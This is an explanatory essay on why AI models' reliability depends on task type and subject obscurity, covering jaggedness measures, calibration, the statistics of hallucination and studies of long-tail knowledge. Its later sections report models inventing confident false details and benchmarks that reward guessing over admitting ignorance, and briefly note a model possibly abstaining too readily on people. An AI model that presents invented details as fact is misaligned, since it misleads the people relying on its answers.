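# Why AI reliability depends on the task: overviews, recommendations and obscure subjects

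## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable at one task and not at another?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, systems that learn from very large collections of text how to continue a piece of writing. They answer almost any request in much the same fluent tone, but the reliability of their answers varies a good deal more than the tone. Suppose somebody asks the same chatbot to explain photosynthesis, recommend a laptop for editing video while travelling, and describe the career of a minor nineteenth-century railway engineer. The chatbot gives a confident, page-long answer each time, but a correct answer requires something different in each case.

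An overview is a general account of a subject, such as an explanation of photosynthesis. That explanation has to say correctly that plants use light to turn water and carbon dioxide into sugar, and that they give off oxygen. But it can introduce chlorophyll early or late, and thousands of differently worded texts could do this well.

The laptop request is for a recommendation, which names and ranks options for a particular person's purpose. This requires facts about the machines on sale this month, facts about the buyer that the buyer may never have mentioned (budget, software, how much weight is tolerable), and a judgement about which considerations should take priority. A recommendation can put the wrong machine first even when every sentence in it is true.

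An AI system has hardly any freedom in describing the engineer's career. He was born in a particular year, served his apprenticeship with one firm, and built certain bridges and no others, so a plausible but wrong date is still an error. An obituary and a few lines in a company history may be the only record of these facts.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, illustrates this on a small scale with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia writes each solved puzzle as a "sentence" in a language of 17 symbols, with the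 starting board first, then the tile that moves at each step, then a full stop. A model that predicts the next symbol in the solution is therefore predicting the next move. Similarly, to predict well what follows "the capital of France is", a model needs something that functions as knowledge of the answer, even though nobody gives it a list of facts labelled as facts.

Pretraining produces a system that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People or automated graders score its answers, and developers adjust the model towards answers that score well.

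When such an assistant answers from memory, it consults no documents and rebuilds the answer from the internal numbers it stored in training. Many assistants can also search the web and answer from the pages they fetch. The quality of the answer then depends on which pages the search returns and how accurately the model uses them. A question about photosynthesis hardly needs a search, but one about this month's laptop prices does, because those prices are newer than the training text.

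A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, such as an invented birth date or an invented book. Abstention is declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If an assistant gives a hundred dates and puts each at 80% likely, about eighty of them should be correct. An assistant can be well calibrated on a question without knowing the answer. For example, if it has no information about an obscure engineer and says so, it is well calibrated on that question, even though it gives little help.

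### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best, and reliability is whether it does it every time. People who build AI tests, known as benchmarks, measure both by running the same question repeatedly. They count a question as solved for capability if at least one attempt succeeds, and for reliability only if every attempt does. The gap between the two scores grows quickly with the number of attempts. If an assistant answers correctly 97 times in 100 and its errors are random, it has an 88.5% chance of getting four answers in a row right, but only about a 54% chance of getting twenty. In practice, errors are seldom random. A system may always fail one question and never fail the next, and its overall score doesn't show whether its errors are random or concentrated on particular questions.

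Consistency now accounts for much of the difference between leading models on some hard tests. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested each model three times on 161 questions about scientific images. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of them (64%) correctly on all three runs. The models solved similar numbers of questions at least once, but the top scorers solved them more consistently. Somebody who can check an answer and ask again can manage with a model that is sometimes right, but somebody who will act on the first reply needs a reliable one.

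### The jagged frontier

Jaggedness means that a system does some tasks well and others badly, in a pattern that doesn't match what people find easy or hard. The word became common after an experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in mid-2023. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and whose results first circulated in September 2023. Each consultant first did a task without AI, to set a baseline, and was then randomly assigned to continue without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus some videos and documents on how to prompt it.

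One arm of the experiment, with 385 consultants, developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 small tasks, among them proposing ten ideas and drafting press copy. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 handled such work well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that human graders scored about 32% higher. (The blog One Useful Thing, in a co-author's account of the working paper, gave 40% for quality; the published figure is lower.)

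The other 373 consultants received a spreadsheet and interview notes from an invented company and had to tell its chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the prompting materials. On average, the share was 19 percentage points lower in the two GPT-4 groups than in the group without AI, which the paper's abstract gives as "19%". It is less certain that the prompting materials made the results worse, because the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was significant only at the 10% level.

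Wrong recommendations also read better when consultants had GPT-4. Graders who did not know the correct brand scored each recommendation for coherence on a ten-point scale. Among consultants who picked the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it.

The experiment has several limitations. The researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would fail it without careful guidance, and they revised it through several rounds of pretesting until it did. One such task shows that the danger exists and that skilled people succumb to it, but not how common such tasks are. The idea of a jagged frontier was also missing from the preregistration, the plan that the researchers filed in advance. The two arms were marked differently, too. Graders rated the shoe work on a scale because it had no single right answer, while a brand was either correct or not.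 GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the numbers are out of date. Still, the failed task was a recommendation, and the company's own documents supplied everything needed to make it, so the failure was not due to an obscure subject.

### Jagged compared with whom?

Researchers have since used the word "jagged" for more than unevenness across tasks. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) also lists studies of unevenness across model sizes, amounts of reasoning and levels of problem difficulty. The most exact definition of unevenness across tasks comes from Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) in a Google DeepMind paper, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They credit the observation to Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and far more for basic perception. They argue that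 jaggedness only makes sense relative to people. Humans are uneven too, so a model is jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern.

For each task, their measure subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, which shows how widely people's scores vary. They cap each result, for instance at three standard deviations either way, so that one superhuman score doesn't dominate the index. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these capped results across all the tasks. A model that beats or trails people by the same margin on every task scores zero.

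In a worked example by Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition, 1.99 standard deviations above the human average of 6.24 (the standard deviation was 3.5). On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2%. Together these results give an index of 1.50. The index falls to 0.91 for the later Gemini 3 Pro, which improved far more on the puzzles than on the mathematics. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration, and two tasks are too few to show that models in general are becoming more even across tasks. The human comparison groups also differ, because the mathematics average comes from experts.

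The definition fits the railway engineer badly. Hardly anyone could describe his career from memory, so a model that knew nothing about him would match the human average and would not count as jagged on that question. But a person asked about someone they have never heard of will usually say "no idea", while a model may invent a birthplace and a list of bridges. An index based only on correct answers gives both replies the same score. For obscure subjects, abstention and calibration therefore matter more than a high score.

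Morris and colleagues also separate the model from the system around it, which may include a search engine or a calculator. Their index compares the model alone with unaided people. Someone who uses an assistant with web search is using the whole system, which may be good at different tasks than the model alone.

### A proof and some coffee mugs

The newest models are still uneven in their reliability. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it the most famous problem in mathematics and reports that the communities around Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, have verified the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work closely over months.

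The same month, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of things that most people can do without effort. It has 544 prompts in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When a family counted only if the model got every variant right on every repeated attempt, the same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

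The contrast is real, but the proof and the exam have different standards for success. A proof has to succeed only once, after any number of failed attempts, and a mechanical checker can confirm it, whereas the exam requires success every time. When one success in several attempts is enough, those top five models score 100% on the exam's families, so they can do the easy tasks, but not dependably.

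The exam's design also exaggerates the problem somewhat. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model on a trial panel had failed it at least once, and they wanted failures that would look absurd. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which makes the exam less useful for judging how reliably a model writes about photosynthesis or an engineer's life.

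Contrasts between AI systems' strong and weak tasks go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compared a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a model that read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time. By September, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reported that the best model scored 66.7% on the same benchmark, up from 13.3% a year earlier, while people scored 90.7%.

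### Type of task and familiarity of subject

The three requests suggest that assistants explain familiar subjects well, give weaker advice on what to choose, and invent details about little-known things. This pattern mixes the type of task (overview, recommendation or statement of particular facts) with familiarity, meaning how much the training text contains about the subject. Photosynthesis and the engineer differ in both respects, so a good answer about one and a bad answer about the other cannot show which difference is responsible. Requests that differ in only one respect would separate the two effects.

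| Type of task | Familiar subject | Obscure subject |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Explain photosynthesis | Explain how one small canal company raised its money |
| Recommendation | Choose among best-selling laptops | Choose a reed for a rare historical woodwind |
| Particular facts | Give the career of Isambard Kingdom Brunel | Give the career of a minor railway engineer |

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) provides a theoretical reason to expect familiarity to matter whatever the task. It represents an AI model's knowledge as scattered points along a line, with the model estimating the answers in between. Expected squared error is zero at a known point and greatest in the middle of a gap, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length.

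Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons would halve every span but leave that 80% unchanged. A benchmark average can therefore overstate a system's reliability, and people who rely on it may misjudge the system's range. The calculation assumes that questions are spread evenly along the bridge. Real questions probably cluster around popular subjects, where the spans are short, so the average user's experience would be better than the bridge suggests.

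This pattern can be tested, and some results would count against it. If an assistant gets Brunel's career right but invents the minor engineer's, the subject's familiarity is a more likely cause than the type of task, which hasn't changed. If it chooses badly even among laptops with hundreds of reviews, the problem is with recommending. The most useful test is the overview of the canal company. If it contains as many inventions as the engineer's biography, then overviews are not inherently safer, and the explanation of photosynthesis was good because of its subject. Marking complicates this comparison, because an overview can be vague where a biography has to give a year.

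## Why does accuracy fall as a subject becomes more obscure?

Thousands of web pages give Isambard Kingdom Brunel's date of birth, while a minor railway engineer's may appear in only one digitised obituary. A language model can train on all of these sources and still retain only Brunel's date. Experiments on how models store facts during training explain much of the difference, as does a statistical argument about facts that follow no pattern.

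### What a single mention leaves behind

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked a model as it learned new facts. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose training text and partly trained versions are public, from several of those versions. Every 100 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the model's internal numbers after a batch of text), they added passages about things GPT-4 had made up, such as a government of Mars, which OLMo could not have seen before. After each step, they measured how much probability OLMo gave to the right words in test sentences about these things.

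The probability rose within a few steps of each mention, then fell as training moved on to other text. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last mention removed roughly the same share of the original gain. Ten mentions left a larger gain than one, because each rise added to what remained of the previous one. Exact copies of a passage raised the probability more at first than reworded versions did, but that gain faded faster, and by the end of the run the two gains were about equal.

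Whether a model retains a fact therefore depends on the interval between mentions in its training text. The gains from each mention add up, until the right answer becomes the most likely one, only if the next mention comes before the last gain has faded completely. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that still works the "learnability threshold". They suggest that mentions of obscure facts are further apart than this, in which case longer training on the same mix of text would not help. The threshold is partly an extrapolation, since they extended the fading curves beyond the training steps they had run. Their models were also small, at 1 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one gained more from each mention, so today's far larger models can probably learn a fact from fewer mentions.

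*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the fall in accuracy to the training objective. On average, training adjusts the model towards a fact in proportion to how often the fact appears, and adjustments for more common material overwrite the small, irregular ones for rare facts. Some accuracy is also lost later, when the model writes its answer. Many systems pick each next word from a shortlist of likely candidates, and the right word for an obscure fact may be too improbable to make the list even if the model retains a trace of the fact.

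### Why the invented answer has the right shape

The model may gradually lose the obituary's date, but training on thousands of other obituaries reinforces the patterns they share. For example, a birth date has a day, a month and a year, and a Victorian engineer's birth year falls in a fairly narrow range.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, separated these two kinds of learning. They trained a small model on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six details, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Very early on, the model learned which dates and universities occur and how often, but not which belonged to whom. Its performance then stalled at the level an ideal model would reach without knowing anything about any individual. The length of the stall was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data,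 and the model began to connect names with details only after the stall ended. When some people appeared much more often than others, the stall was shorter, but the model then learned about the rare people more slowly.

They also tested the model on people who were absent from the training text. It favoured particular wrong birth dates for them, whereas a model with no information would spread its probability over all the dates in their usual proportions. It began to do this at the same time as it learned true facts about the people it had trained on. It was less confident about the absent people than about the others, but still more confident than it should have been. It had learned to connect names with dates, and it did so for any name. The model was tiny and trained only on biographies, so the timing may differ in a commercial one.

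In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Each answer was a possible birthday in the requested format, and nothing in it would have warned a reader that it was wrong.

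### A floor under the error rate

The statistical argument doesn't depend on how a particular network stores anything. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start from a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. Take a training text with ten birthday statements. Five give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and two other people get one statement each. Two statements in ten concern somebody who appears exactly once, so Turing's estimate is that about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern somebody new. (Ten statements are far too few for a dependable estimate, but a collection the size of the web gives a good one.)

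Suppose people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the source mentions them. About 20% of the questions will then be about someone who isn't in the training text. A model that imitates the source will usually answer these with a date, because the source gives dates. It has no information for choosing among the 365 possible dates, so it will be right about once in 365 times and get nearly all of these questions wrong.

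Kalai and Vempala proved this for a model that produces statements without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to questions and answers, and to training text that sometimes contains "I don't know". In their version, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million examples, s at 20% and perfect calibration, the floor on the error rate is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%, where the last term corrects for sample size. Some calibrated model can provably get its error down to about 20.1%, so the floor is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. With only a million examples,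 the correction for sample size is nearly 12 percentage points, and the guaranteed floor falls below 8%.

The proof uses once-mentioned facts only to estimate how many facts the training text lacks, and the errors in the proof fall on those missing facts. It doesn't show that models get once-mentioned facts wrong. A model that memorised perfectly would reproduce the engineer's date from a single obituary. Real models lose much of what they see once, as the OLMo experiment showed, so their error rate can be well above the floor. The 20% is also an average over questions that include many about Einstein, so somebody who asks only about minor engineers will meet a much higher error rate.

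The proof assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, that each fact has a single wording, and that the answers follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from another's. Mistakes and varied wording would tend to raise the error rate, while patterns lower it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that the training text repeats, or to get arithmetic wrong, since it can learn the rule. Most details of an engineer's life are partly predictable. His exact birthday is arbitrary, but a model can narrow down the decade of his birth from the bridges he built.

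The remaining assumption is calibration, which in this proof means that the probability a model gives to statements matches how often such statements occur in its source. Pretraining produces calibration almost automatically. If a model gave a whole class of statements too much probability, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, and training makes this kind of adjustment.

A model can avoid this minimum error rate by abstaining, because its answers then no longer match the patterns of web text. People rarely publish a page to say that they don't know when an engineer was born, so a model that imitates the web rarely gives that answer either. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. That response is much more common in its output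 than in web text, so δ is large and the formula no longer guarantees any errors. Such a system can still express its uncertainty accurately, which is calibration in the everyday sense. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that have had no post-training. They argue that it persists in finished assistants because tests give no credit for admitting ignorance.

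More training text alone doesn't prevent hallucination in the Kalai–Vempala framework. The 2023 paper left this open, because under the weaker of its two sets of assumptions, the floor on hallucination sinks as the text grows and eventually disappears. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, closed that gap by looking at how much probability a model gives to statements absent from its training text, which they call its innovation rate. They show that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Only a model that just repeated its training text would be safe. The result still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for most other knowledge.

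### Counting the documents

Researchers had measured the effect of rarity before they had this theory. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched the training text of several open models for documents relevant to thousands of quiz questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

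Rare questions might be inherently harder, so researchers also tested whether having fewer relevant documents lowers accuracy. They removed every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text, and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the original model had already done badly on those. In a separate check, people scored best on the rare questions, which suggests that these aren't harder in themselves. This evidence is weaker because the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them.

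Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more web text would help much, because the five large text collections they compared all had little material on the same subjects. The number of relevant documents per question had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 across the collections. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) later found that, across many languages, how often a fact appears in the training data predicts whether a model recalls it. This relationship appears early in pretraining and strengthens as training continues.

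Counting documents requires access to the training text, which most developers keep private. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) therefore used a subject's popularity as a stand-in for how often the web discusses it. The paper introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short questions generated from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Most later work on obscure subjects also uses some measure of popularity as a stand-in.

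### Rivers, disasters and cars

People often want a general account of a subject, not the single fact that a quiz question tests. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) tested such accounts in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, using 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. Within each category, they ranked subjects by their English Wikipedia page views in 2024 and split the ranking into three tiers, each with a third of the views. Of the nearly 41,000 rivers with a page, only 81 make up the top tier, including the Yangtze and the Rio Grande. The bottom tier includes the Pequonnock River and the Renault Avantime.

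GPT-5 and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote about every item from memory. Another language model split each answer into claims, usually 25 to 30, and checked each one against the item's Wikipedia page. Factual precision is the share of claims that the page supported.

| Model and subject | Well known | Middle | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
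| GPT-5, disasters | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5, cars | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B, rivers | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, disasters | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B, cars | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, rivers | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, disasters | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, cars | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Precision falls from tier to tier in every row. Because the task was the same throughout, these results separate the effect of familiarity from that of task type, unlike the comparison of photosynthesis with the engineer. The models also wrote almost as much about obscure items as about familiar ones. GPT-5's answers on rivers went from about 12 sentences to 10, and from 30 claims to 27. Across the three models, the vocabulary was less varied for obscure rivers and disasters, as would be expected if the models were filling space with statements that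 are generally true of rivers or disasters.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the exact figures, because a claim can be true even if the item's page doesn't support it. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength, and the checker accepted this only when it could also read other Wikipedia pages that link to Edouard's. Obscure items tend to have shorter pages, so this problem could exaggerate the gap between well-known and obscure items. When Braslavski and colleagues added Wikipedia search results to the evidence, GPT-5's gap shrank by nearly half, to 13 percentage points for rivers, 14 for disasters and 8 for cars. But most of the change came from lower scores on the well-known items. Extra evidence doesn't change whether a claim is true, so the checker, itself a small model, probably missed the relevant paragraph among the others.

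Braslavski and colleagues compared the river lengths in the answers with those in Wikidata, a check that doesn't depend on how long a Wikipedia page is. Llama was off by an average of 63% on obscure rivers and 7% on famous ones, and Qwen by 80% and 3%. The pattern was much weaker for GPT-5, whose average error was 10% on famous rivers, 4% on the middle tier and 17% on obscure ones. Its typical error in kilometres rose steadily, from 51 to 67 to 99, although obscure rivers are generally shorter. GPT-5 also gave a usable length for only 420 obscure rivers, compared with Qwen's 507, so it seems to have left out the figure more often. Wikidata also contains mistakes, such as a length of 1.6 miles for the Chicago River, where Wikipedia had 156.

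The test leaves out truly obscure subjects. Braslavski and colleagues excluded every item whose page was shorter than 200 characters or which Wikipedia's editors had marked as a stub, because there would have been too little text to check the claims against. This removed more than half of the rivers with an English page, and Wikidata lists about ten times as many rivers as have a page at all. Even the bottom tier includes subjects as well documented as the River Yare in Norfolk. An engineer known from one obituary would be far more obscure than anything in that tier, and precision for him might well be lower, but the table has no data on such subjects.

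### When obscurity leads to shorter answers

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list all the facts they could about a subject as short statements. They measured precision, as Braslavski and colleagues had, and also recall, the share of facts in a reference collection that the model's list covered. The collection for each subject held its Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. One experiment compared 200 subjects at each of three levels of popularity, measured by the number of Wikidata statements about the subject.

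| Model | Precision: low, middle, high popularity | Recall: low, middle, high popularity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76, 0.75, 0.79 | 0.24, 0.29, 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.63 | 0.26, 0.28, 0.36 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 0.08, 0.06, 0.08 |

GPT-5.4 covered far less about unpopular subjects than popular ones, but its statements about them were nearly as accurate. DeepSeek's accuracy and coverage both fell, mostly between the high and middle levels of popularity. Llama 4 Scout covered so little of any subject that popularity made hardly any difference. Each figure is based on 1,000 sampled statements, so gaps of two or three percentage points may be due to chance.

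GPT-5.4's precision held up, whereas GPT-5's had dropped by 14 to 25 points in the other test. The instructions are one likely reason. Giordano and Razniewski told the models that five or ten facts might be enough for a less popular subject, and that they should return an empty list for one they didn't know. The models could therefore write less about obscure subjects, whereas the answers about rivers stayed almost the same length. The subjects were also better documented. Each had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, ten times the minimum for the rivers, and a language model had screened out names it rated as uninformative or ambiguous. The wider evidence also made it less likely that a true statement would count as unsupported. The two tests used different models as well, and no experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

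Allowing models to return nothing worked better for some than for others. Giordano and Razniewski also asked about 100 things that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the Dresden U-Bahn. GPT-5.4 produced statements for 22 of them, DeepSeek for 43 and Llama for 91. DeepSeek wrote the most when it did answer, with some 45 statements per subject, compared with about 10 for GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 also abstained most often when the subject was a person. It returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, while no other category had more than 16 empty lists. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes the model less likely to answer questions about individuals. If so, low recall on a little-known person can partly reflect that training and doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

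### What popularity counts miss

Researchers use page views and Wikidata statements as proxies for how often the training text states a particular fact, which outsiders usually cannot see. The connection can be loose, because even a famous person's life contains many facts that hardly anyone has written down. Kandpal and colleagues found that among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy.

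Shared names cause a different problem. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 repeated names among the rivers in their starting set. A model asked about the Argentine one may accurately describe the American one instead, which would make its answer wrong. Sharing a name with something famous can therefore reduce accuracy more than obscurity alone.

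Popularity also depends on who is reading. The correlation between English and Chinese page views was 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for disasters, so a disaster that is well known to Chinese readers can easily fall in the English bottom tier. When the three models wrote in Chinese, their precision was lower at every level of popularity, and GPT-5 scored between 0.35 and 0.50. Part of that drop comes from the checker, because its Chinese version scored about 8 points too low on answers that people had already marked in English. Badhe and colleagues also describe real causes: many languages have less text, and models break their words into more, smaller pieces, which makes the text harder to learn from.

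Specialist subjects can be familiar to a profession but rare on the web. Badhe and colleagues cite work in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant symptoms, so the difficulty there involves more than remembering a fact.

Page views can overstate how much training text covers a recent event and understate how important an older subject once was. Hurricane Beryl struck in 2024 and is in the top tier by that year's page views, but a model whose training text ends before the storm contains nothing about it. Badhe and colleagues contrast such events with the "forgotten past", people and places that mattered in their time but left few traces on the modern web, often because their records were digitised late or not at all. The railway engineer may have been well known in his county in 1860, but a model can learn that only from records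 that someone has since scanned.

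## Why does a system invent details instead of saying it does not know?

A model that has lost the engineer's birth date can't give the right one, but that doesn't explain why it gives a wrong date instead of saying it does not know. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know or asked for context, as a person who had never seen the abbreviation probably would.

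### Why guessing scores better

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. Kalai and colleagues point out that over thousands of questions, even a model that guesses birthdays at random will outscore one that answers "I don't know".

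In 2025 Kalai and colleagues proposed taking points away for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, where t is a probability such as 0.75, a wrong answer has to cost t/(1 − t) points. The average score for guessing is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points. Ordinary marking corresponds to t = 0, where there is no penalty and every guess is worth making.

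Exams for people, such as India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties for decades, and candidates knew the rule beforehand. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to do the same by stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. Without a stated penalty, a model cannot adjust its guessing to the harm an error would cause. That harm varies widely. For example, a wrong capacity limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

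Most of the tests that developers compete on give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this in nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed. The other, WildBench, scores replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help with the user's problem and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

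The less trustworthy of two models can score higher on accuracy. This happened with two small OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Reply | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

The older o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although more than three quarters of its replies were false. If each error lost one point, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and overtook o4-mini on accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%. Per hundred questions, it gave 5.8 more right answers and 55.9 more wrong ones. Only about one in eleven of these extra answers was right, compared with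 43% of the answers it had given without those instructions, so GPT-5-mini had been abstaining on roughly the right questions.

The same marking can discourage developers from fixing the problem. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also removed some right answers, so accuracy fell for all four models, including from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. With a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard improved all four scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question.

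The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Even a model that is clearly told the penalty for errors can therefore guess too often, because it overestimates its chance of being right.

The arithmetic is sound, but showing that benchmarks cause the guessing is harder. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose training data, designs and finished models by their benchmark scores, which favours models that guess. But they compare only finished models, and do not develop the same model under two marking schemes to see whether how often it guesses changes. The pressure to score well also has limits, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy.

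### When the name is familiar and the facts are missing

Some assistants do decline to answer, and researchers have partly traced how they do it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, and followed how some features strengthen or suppress others.

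The researchers found that Claude declines to answer by default. One set of features is active on any question and makes the model more likely to reply that it lacks the information. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for "known entities" becomes active and suppresses this default, so Claude answers. When it is about "Michael Batkin", a name the model doesn't recognise, Claude declines. The researchers then deliberately caused a hallucination by switching on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and Claude stated quite consistently that he plays chess.

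The same failure can occur without interference. If Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the "known entities" feature may still become active and suppress the refusal. The model then answers without the facts it needs and invents plausible details.

This suggests that partial familiarity may be riskier than none. If an engineer's name appears in dozens of lists of company officers but only one obituary describes his or her life, the name could well be familiar enough to stop the model from saying it does not know. Anthropic didn't test people of this kind systematically, and it cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

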